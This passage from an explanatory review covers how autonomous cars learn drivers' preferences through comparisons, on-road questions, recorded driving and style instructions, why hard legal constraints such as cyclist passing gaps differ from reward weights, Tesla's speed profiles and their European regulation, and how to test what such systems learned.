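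Learned weights can also be too extreme. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) describes software that learned fast and timid driving styles in GT7, a racing game. For the timid style, the collision weight rose from its default of 0.5 to 2.4, and the weight for overtaking fell to zero. For the fast style, the collision weight fell to almost zero. Software can therefore wrongly infer that a driver who likes speed doesn't care about collisions. Mo and colleagues' fixed weight for collision risk would prevent this.

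### Questions during the drive

A car could also ask the driver a question when it needs the answer. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) train software in advance on many possible preferences about lanes, speed, acceleration and following distance. On the road, the software estimates how much an answer would improve its next decision, and asks only if that estimate exceeds a threshold.

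Suppose the car is stuck behind a slow lorry, and the driver is equally likely to be assertive or cautious. To an assertive driver, overtaking on the right is worth 10 points and slowing down 4. To a cautious one, they are worth 2 and 8. Without asking, either action is worth 6 on average. If the car knew which kind of driver it had, it could always take the better action, worth 9 on average, so the answer is worth 3 points. If the car were already 90 per cent sure that the driver was assertive, the answer would be worth only 0.6. (The formula printed in the paper picks the best action for each kind of driver before averaging, which always gives a value of zero. Anyone reusing it should follow the description in the text instead.)

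On a simulated highway, 22 people compared this method with asking questions at random and with asking whenever the software was uncertain. This method used an average of 8.2 questions and never the same one twice in a row. Among people who cared more about speed than about lanes, the car's average speed differed from the preferred one by 7.9 per cent with this method, 11.3 per cent with random questions and 14.7 per cent with the uncertainty rule.

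However, the participants had already stated their preferred lane and speed in a survey, and the researchers asked them to express consistent preferences. A settings menu could have recorded the same information, so the study doesn't show that a few questions can uncover a preference the driver hasn't thought about. The software also assumes people answer immediately, which Myers and colleagues acknowledge is hard in city traffic. They suggest predicting several steps ahead so that the car can ask earlier.

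### Learning from recorded driving

A system can learn people's habits from recordings of their driving, without asking them questions. But those habits are an imperfect guide to how people want a car to drive them. Basu and colleagues report that, in an earlier study, people thought they wanted an autonomous car to drive like them but actually wanted a more defensive one.

*Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses driving recordings to personalise a vision-language-action model. Thirty people drove 20 scenarios in the CARLA driving simulator, using a steering wheel and pedals. The scenarios included getting past an opening car door and merging into slow traffic. Each person also filled in a questionnaire about their background, driving history and usual reasons for driving.

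The software sums up each driver's habits in a user embedding, which is a list of numbers. One neural network computes it from the questionnaire. Another turns a stretch of recorded driving into a list of the same length. Training makes the two lists similar if they come from the same driver and dissimilar if they don't. The training error for each stretch is

−log( exp(similarity to the driver's own questionnaire / τ) / sum of exp(similarity / τ) over all drivers )

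where τ is a constant that controls how sharply the software separates drivers. With three drivers and τ at 0.5, suppose a stretch has a similarity of 0.9 to its own driver's questionnaire and 0.3 and 0.1 to the others. The fraction is 0.67 and the error 0.41. If the 0.9 and the 0.3 were swapped, the error would be 1.61.

During training, the software learns from the recordings which kinds of driving tend to go with which questionnaire answers. Afterwards, it computes the embedding from the questionnaire alone, in effect predicting a new driver's habits from their background. Two people with identical answers would therefore get the same embedding, even if one of them always gave cyclists more room.

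Wang and colleagues started with SimLingo, an existing model that plans a path from camera images. They added a component that makes small corrections to its speed and steering, and trained it by reinforcement learning. The software generates four candidate outputs and favours those that earn more reward than the average of the four. The reward for learning habits is based on how closely an action matches what the driver did in the recording.

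### Adding an instruction about style

To teach short instructions, Wang and colleagues use a different reward:

reward = safety weight × safety + efficiency weight × efficiency + comfort weight × comfort

Safety is 1 if the time to a possible collision stays above a minimum, and 0 otherwise. Efficiency is highest at the preferred speed and falls exponentially as the car's speed moves away from it. Comfort is 1 if steering and acceleration stay within limits, and 0 otherwise. GPT-5 reads the instruction and a description of the scene, then proposes the weights, the preferred speed and the other limits. Experts review its proposals.

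For example, "I'm in a rush" might set the three weights to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the preferred speed to 11 metres per second and the minimum time to collision to 2 seconds. A cautious instruction might set the weights to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the speed to 7 metres per second and the time to 4 seconds. If efficiency falls by a factor of e^0.2 for each metre per second away from the preferred speed, a smooth drive at 11 metres per second, with 3 seconds to a possible collision, scores 1.00 under the hurried settings and 0.39 under the cautious ones. A smooth drive at 7 metres per second, with 5 seconds to a possible collision, scores 0.72 under the hurried settings and 1.00 under the cautious ones.

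The model receives the embedding and the instruction together, so habits and instructions can reinforce each other. In an emergency-braking test, adding an aggressive instruction raised the speed for a driver with a fast profile from 8.1 to 9.6 metres per second and lowered the driving score, which combines progress with safe driving, from 95.1 to 84.0. The score fell by 2 points or less for the other three drivers compared.

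The nine instructions for each scenario concerned only driving style, covering aggressive, neutral and conservative driving at three levels of directness. The reward has no term for the type of object, so "I'm tired" can make the whole drive gentler, but there is no separate weight to adjust for a request to keep farther from cyclists.

The researchers tested the model on Bench2Drive, a set of simulated driving tasks, and ended a run at the first collision. They compared it with SimLingo and with a version of their own model whose reward weights stayed fixed:

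| System | Instruction | Driving score | Success rate | Speed (m/s) | Travel time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | Aggressive | 78.6 | 65.8% | 7.66 | 25.4 |
| SimLingo | Conservative | 78.2 | 65.6% | 7.21 | 33.0 |
| Fixed weights | Aggressive | 82.2 | 71.0% | 7.86 | 19.7 |
| Fixed weights | Conservative | 81.5 | 71.1% | 7.75 | 22.5 |
| *Drive My Way* | Aggressive | 79.5 | 67.4% | 7.72 | 26.9 |
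| *Drive My Way* | Conservative | 82.7 | 71.6% | 6.18 | 47.4 |

The full system responded much more strongly to instructions than the other systems did, mostly by slowing down when the instruction was conservative. It drove hardly faster than SimLingo when the instruction was aggressive. It still failed more than a quarter of its runs under every instruction.

### Whether people recognised the drivers

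To test the embeddings, Wang and colleagues grouped drivers with similar recordings and checked whether the model's drives fell into the right driver's group. This happened for 92 per cent of drives for two drivers from the training data, and 83 per cent for two drivers who were not in it. A rival method that takes a weighting of speed against comfort as input scored between 25 and 58 per cent. Ten evaluators rated how closely the drives resembled the driver's own. The model's average ratings were 7.8 to 8.7 out of 10, and the rival's were 3.5 to 6.2.

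These results show that the model can imitate a driver's general style, even for drivers it hasn't seen. But matching a driver's style group doesn't show that the model has captured what is particular to that person. And the evaluators judged resemblance, not whether the driver would enjoy the ride. Given Basu and colleagues' finding about defensive cars, the driver might not want a perfect imitation.

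Five evaluators also watched clips of drives made under different instructions and rated how well each drive followed its instruction, how smooth and efficient it was, and how safe it seemed. *Drive My Way* scored highest throughout. However, two evaluators rated the conservative drives highest in every scenario and for every system, and two others always rated the aggressive drives highest. The ratings therefore probably reflect both the evaluators' own tastes and how well the car followed the instruction.

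### Spoken requests on real roads

Wang and colleagues tested their system only in simulation and plan to try it on real vehicles. They describe an earlier system, Talk2Drive, whose developers ran field experiments in 2024. It used GPT-4 to turn a passenger's commands into driving decisions, and people took over from the car less often. These tests covered simplified intersections and parking with few other road users. Takeovers are a more useful measure for a carmaker than a resemblance score because they reflect whether people accept the car's driving. But fewer takeovers in easy settings don't show that a car can follow the same requests when it has to merge or brake hard.

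*SAFe-Copilot* (Nguyen, Aasi and colleagues, 2025) also identifies particular objects, but without speech. It uses a vision-language model to infer the driver's intention from camera images and a description of the driver's steering and pedal use. In one scenario, the driver braked hard and glanced left as a fire engine approached, and the model inferred that the driver was giving way to it. The model then chooses the driver's plan or the car's, or combines them. Survey participants agreed with its decisions in 92 per cent of cases.

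Nguyen and colleagues use this inference for the current decision and don't store a preference. A carmaker could apply the same idea to old recordings and have a model label each swerve with the object that probably caused it. The software could then compare how much room a driver leaves for cyclists and for parked cars, a difference that an embedding of overall style can't represent. The labels would be guesses, so the carmaker could check the most important ones by asking the driver comparison questions.

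### What each source costs and can reveal

The amounts in this table come from different tests and show only the rough scale of the effort:

| Source | What the driver does | Amount in the tests | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons before driving (Bıyık and Sadigh) | Watches pairs of drives and picks one | About 70 questions for sensible driving | Trade-offs between listed features |
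| Comparisons with reasons (Basu and colleagues) | Also names the deciding feature | Up to 40 questions in simulation | Which listed feature mattered |
| Questions on the road (Myers and colleagues) | Chooses between two actions | About 8 questions | What the driver wants in situations that arise |
| Emotion scores (Mo and colleagues) | Rides while the car measures emotions | 256 simulated drives | Which whole drives felt better |
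| Recorded driving (Wang and colleagues) | Drives, and fills in a questionnaire | 20 scenarios per driver | General habits |
| Style instructions (Wang and colleagues) | Says one sentence | Immediate once the model is trained | The style wanted now |
| Steering with speech (Abi Nader and colleagues) | Turns the wheel and says why | Up to 4 corrections in a simulated drive | Which listed object to avoid |

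Seventy questions is a lot to ask of someone who has just bought a car, and the number would probably grow if each type of object had its own weight. A better starting estimate would reduce it. Bıyık's method can start from recorded driving and refine the estimate with comparisons, so the questions could focus on what the recordings leave unclear. For example, a question could compare the way the driver usually passes a cyclist with a version that leaves more room. If the driver chooses the second, the software shouldn't copy how they pass cyclists.

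## Limit what a preference may change, and test what was learned

Some drivers habitually pass close to cyclists. A car that learned from them could infer this preference quite accurately, but acting on it would put cyclists at risk. A preference about puddles or dipping sauce mostly affects the person who holds it, whereas this one affects cyclists, who have no say in the car's settings. A preference like this needs a limit that the driver's behaviour can't change.

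Traffic law sets one limit on what a preference may change. In Germany, for example, motorists must leave at least 1.5 metres when they overtake a cyclist in a built-up area, and at least 2 metres elsewhere.

### Why a weight is not a limit

Cars like the one Abi Nader and colleagues simulated drive whichever path has the highest weighted score, so nothing but the weights keeps them away from a cyclist. Suppose a car in the centre of its lane would pass a cyclist with 0.8 metres to spare. Moving over by x metres widens the gap to 0.8 + x but takes the car off its line. With an invented reward,

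score = −c × (2 − gap)² − k × x²

where c is the cyclist weight and k the lane weight. The score is highest at x = 1.2 × c / (c + k).

A hard constraint works differently. The software discards every path with a gap below 1.5 metres before it compares scores, then picks the best of the rest:

| Driver | Cyclist weight | Lane weight | Gap with weights only (m) | Gap with a hard constraint (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
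| Careful | 4 | 1 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| Less careful | 1 | 1 | 1.40 | 1.50 |
| Passes close | 0.25 | 1 | 1.04 | 1.50 |
| Careful, but hates leaving the lane | 4 | 10 | 1.14 | 1.50 |

The last driver has the same cyclist weight as the first, but the car still breaks the law because the lane weight is too high relative to the cyclist weight. Setting a minimum cyclist weight would therefore not be enough to keep the car within the law.

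If a lorry is coming the other way, there may be no lawful way to overtake, so the software needs a permitted alternative, such as staying behind the bicycle. The car also has to allow for measurement error. If its sensors can overestimate the gap by 0.2 metres, it has to plan for 1.7 metres to keep the 1.5-metre minimum.

The driver can still take the wheel and pass a cyclist at a metre, since the constraint restricts only what the car does by itself. But the software shouldn't learn from that correction. If it did, the cyclist weight would keep falling with no visible effect, and the car might suddenly pass much closer if it failed to recognise a cyclist as one the rule protects.

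### A fixed core beside adjustable styles

One design prevents users from changing the safety part of the reward. Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, trained a simulated car by trial and error with a reward in five parts. The core part has fixed weights. It rewards progress along the route and penalises collisions, leaving the road, crossing into oncoming lanes and speeding. The other four reward aggressiveness, comfort, speed and efficiency, and the user sets the weight of each.

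During training, the software chose random style weights for each run and replayed old experience under different weights. One neural network therefore learned to drive under any combination of weights, so a user can change the driving style without retraining the network.

The styles were easy to tell apart. On a right turn at a junction, the car reached about 4.1 metres per second with all the style weight on speed, and averaged about 2 with all of it on comfort. Sideways acceleration peaked at 4.2 metres per second squared in the aggressive style and was 0.9 in the comfortable one. The speed preference is well designed because its reward is highest at a target based on the speed limit, so someone who asks for as much speed as possible gets a car that keeps close to the limit.

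Aggressiveness has no such ceiling, and the core reward only penalizes crashing. At the paper's printed values, a crash subtracts 5 points and ending the run subtracts another 5, before adjustments for severity. Cornering at 4.2 metres per second squared earns 0.42 points every tenth of a second if aggressiveness has all the style weight. A few seconds of hard cornering would then earn about as many points as a crash loses. The car also loses all its future reward when it crashes, which is a further deterrent but still doesn't cap aggressiveness.

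The cars drove poorly. Across ten trained cars, seven routes and 540 combinations of style weights, they completed on average 57 per cent of the route and had a driving score of 42 per cent. They hit other vehicles at a rate of 0.0040 per unit of time and other objects at 0.0038. If the unit is a second, which fits the length of the runs, that is roughly one collision every two minutes.

Surmann and colleagues conclude that the car adapts its style while still avoiding collisions, but they don't report collisions separately for each style, so we can't tell whether the fixed core protected other road users from the aggressive setting. The car also ignored traffic lights, and it didn't learn anyone's preferences because the researchers set the style weights themselves.

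### Personal choices inside the constraints

The other design uses hard constraints. In *Coloring Between the Lines*, Silver, Jenamani and colleagues (2025) built it for robots that feed people, clean and fetch things. Before each bite, the feeding robot must make several choices together, such as where to put the plate, how to position its arm, which sauce to use and what signal to wait for. Engineers write conditions that these choices must always meet, for example that the arm can reach the plate without hitting anything.

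Usually many answers meet these conditions, and the robot chooses among them by adding conditions learned from the user, such as a limit on how much of their view the arm may block. For sauces, a language model summarises what the person has said and judges whether they would like a given choice.

The robot explores within the same conditions. To learn quickly, it picks the permitted answer for which it is most uncertain whether the person will like it. Silver and colleagues found that the language model was almost always nearly certain of its answers to true-or-false questions, even when it was wrong. Asking for a rating from 0 to 10 and averaging the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, gave a more useful measure of doubt.

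If no answer meets both the required and the personal conditions, the robot drops the personal ones. If the same rule were applied to overtaking, a driver who prefers a gap of 1.6 to 1.8 metres would get it, while one who prefers 1.0 to 1.2 metres would get a lawful gap instead.

Silver and colleagues tested this rule in a simulated kitchen that often ran short of ingredients. The robot that could drop preferences served a meal in every test and met the person's preferences in 21 per cent of them. A version that could not drop preferences served a meal in only 31 per cent of tests and scored 95 per cent for meeting preferences, presumably counting only the meals it served. A person might reasonably prefer no meal to one they dislike, so Silver and colleagues suggest that the robot tell the person when it can't meet their preferences and let them choose. A car shouldn't offer that choice about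 the gap it leaves the cyclist, but it could let the driver choose between overtaking lawfully and waiting.

In a web study, 60 people considered five imaginary meals that differed in the food, the table and whether there was a friend or a television. For each meal, they compared the system's choices with those of a version that didn't learn. They liked the two about equally at the first meal and significantly preferred the learning system at each of the other four (p < 0.005). People's sauce choices also varied, following 29 different sequences over the five meals.

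The method also generalised in a demonstration with a real robot. One participant completed four meals on the website and then ate the fifth with the robot. When the researchers added a drink that had not appeared before, the robot moved the plate and the drink to keep the person's view clear.

Neither test involved a preference that could hurt anyone. The web study covered sauces, signals, talking and blocked views. It shows that people like the personal choices, but it doesn't show that the constraints hold against a determined user. The guarantee also depends on engineers writing the right conditions, as Silver and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a learned preference about cyclists would have no limit if the engineers forgot to write a condition for cyclists.

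### Driving profiles on sale in December 2026

Carmakers already let drivers choose how a car behaves, but drivers do this by picking a setting rather than teaching the car. In the United States, Tesla's supervised driver-assistance system offers modes called Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max, and it can exceed the speed limits it detects, according to Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla’s Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026). Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode* reports that Tesla has described Mad Max as having "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than Hurry. A driver who wants the speed without the lane changes can't express that with a single profile.

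American Tesla owners used to be able to cap how far the car went over the speed limit. TechRadar's *'I wasn't driving'* cites an Electrek report that Tesla replaced this setting with fixed profiles. The article also says an Electrek writer got a speeding ticket after their car reached 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone on the Standard profile.

In October 2025, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, asked Tesla for information about the Mad Max profile and stated that the human driver is fully responsible for obeying traffic law, but it has not ruled on the profiles. Earlier that month, it had opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas with the driver assistance system, based on 58 reports of traffic violations that included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025). Those figures cover the whole system and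 don't show what any profile contributed.

A driverless car has no driver to hold responsible. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists about 1,000 vehicles, four reports and no crashes. The agency has not yet decided whether to grant the petition.

European regulators have restricted the setting itself. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD Supervised in April 2026 after testing it for more than 18 months. RDW judged the system at least as safe as other driver assistance because it strictly monitors the driver (*Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*). Tesla doesn't offer the five American modes in Europe. It offered a "Speed Offset", which let drivers choose a margin above the speed limit, and a contextual setting that follows other traffic.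 The Finnish transport agency, Traficom, says the contextual setting departs from current legislation.

In June, a spokesperson for Sweden's transport administration understood that the country would vote for EU-wide approval only if Tesla removed the speeding function, but the agency that casts the vote had not yet decided. In *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, asked the EU to reject both speed functions.

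On 3 November, RDW approved a cut in the maximum margin over the speed limit from 50 to 10 per cent, according to Afonso (2026) in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. On a 130 km/h motorway, the car can now do at most 143 km/h, down from a theoretical 195. According to Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026), the margin also returns to zero every time the car starts, and Germany had obtained the 10 per cent cap from Tesla before backing EU approval.

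RDW has since approved a further update that requires drivers to separately confirm any maximum speed above the one displayed by scrolling a control on the steering wheel. By then, ten other countries had recognised the Dutch approval, according to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*. EU member states may vote on wider approval on 15 December (ETSC, *Q&A*, 2026). Jakobi (2026), in *Tesla Assisted Driving*, reports that the European Commission has confirmed further conditions for Tesla before the vote.

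The new cap puts a hard limit on the driver's speed preference, but it is higher than the legal limit, so a driver can still set the car to do 33 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. It also depends on the car detecting the right speed limit. The changes made public so far cover speed, driver attention and the system's name, but not how much room the car leaves a cyclist.

### Testing what the system learned

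Testers should first check whether the limit holds. They could simulate a driver who nudges the car towards every cyclist and record the gap each time the car overtakes by itself. If the limit is only a weight, the gaps will keep shrinking as the corrections add up, but if it is a working constraint, they will stop at 1.5 metres. If there are no breaches in n independent overtakes, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the true breach rate is below about 3/n. At that confidence, 300 clean overtakes rule out a rate above about 1 per cent, but not a rate of 1 in 1,000.

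Before the car learns anything, testers could measure each driver's own preference by having them choose the gap they like from replays of lawful overtakes, then choose again a day later to show how consistent they are. These measurements would reveal whether a system has learned only what a typical driver wants. Suppose five drivers prefer gaps of 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4 metres, and the car learns 2.0 for all of them. The average error is only 0.24 metres, even though the car has learned nothing about how the drivers differ. Testers should therefore compare the system with one that gives everyone the average gap.

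Silver and colleagues asked people for their ideal choices just after showing them the system's suggestions, which may have pulled the answers towards the suggestions. In *QuickLAP*'s driving study, the researchers chose the preference, so the study did not measure participants' own preferences.

Testing on objects the system never saw in training exposes a system that has learned the wrong reason for a person's behaviour. For example, a car trained on cones and parked vans could be tested with a cyclist, a skip and a cardboard box. If a driver avoids things that might move, the car should leave extra room for the cyclist but not the skip. A car that has learned to avoid large objects will leave extra room for the skip but not the cyclist. It will do well on the training objects, but its errors on the new ones will depend on their size. Comparing a drill with a laptop can't separate such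 explanations, because the two share too many properties.

Starting people at random settings, which the dial study didn't do, makes it possible to measure how much the default influences them. The measure is the slope of a line fitted to their final settings against their starting ones. Suppose people who start at 0.2 end at 0.45 on average, and people who start at 0.8 end at 0.55. The slope is 0.10/0.60, or 0.17, so the starting point had little influence. If they end at 0.25 and 0.75 instead, the slope is 0.83, and a system that learned from those settings would mostly be learning its own default. Tesla's margin returns to zero, so a driver who leaves it there may likewise have chosen zero or ignored the setting.

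**Measure weights, behaviour and satisfaction separately.** In the overtaking example, cyclist weights of 0.25 and 1 both give a gap of 1.5 metres under the constraint, so a large error in the weight makes no difference on that road. Good results on one measure can hide a failure on another:

| Weights | Behaviour | Satisfaction | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | High | Several sets of weights fit this road, and the car may fail on another |
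| Right | Wrong | Low | The planner or a constraint changed the result |
| Right | Right | Low | A feature is missing, or the person wants something other than what the testers measured |
| Wrong | Wrong | High | People are rating the novelty or being polite |

Silver and colleagues' system predicted people's choices more accurately with each meal, but people preferred it less strongly at the fourth meal than at the third. The researchers suspect that people cared more about the sauces on offer at the third meal. Without the prediction scores, the drop in ratings would have looked like a failure to learn.

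Testers should repeat the test after some weeks to find out whether preferences have changed and whether early satisfaction came from novelty. They should measure the person's own preference again as well as the car's behaviour. If the preferred gap has moved by more than it did between the first two measurements, the person's preference has changed and the car needs to relearn. If the preference is stable but the car's gap has moved, the car has probably been learning from accidents or one-off corrections. Overrides that fall at first and then rise may be a sign of either problem.

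Silver and colleagues simulated changing preferences by shifting what the person liked by up to 10 per cent every 3,000 steps. A system that kept all its old data got worse after each shift. One that cleared its memory at each shift recovered quickly, and one that cleared it on a fixed schedule also recovered but was less stable. Clearing memory at each shift requires knowing when the shift happens, and the simulation supplied that information. A real system would need the person to report the change or would have to detect it.

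**Studies should include the people the system is for.** Of the 60 people in the web study, 47 had never been fed as adults, so most were guessing what they would want. If the intended users rank the methods differently from the other participants, an average over everyone will hide it. For example, the man with quadriplegia ranked the plain joystick first, which none of the able-bodied participants did. There may be few people available with a particular disability, so researchers should report each person's results and compare methods within the same person.

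For a car, the test should also include cyclists. Riders on a closed track could rate each overtake without knowing which driver's preference the car was following. If their ratings fall sharply at gaps that the drivers find comfortable, the drivers' satisfaction scores will not reflect the cyclists' discomfort, and the minimum passing gap may need to be larger than the law requires.
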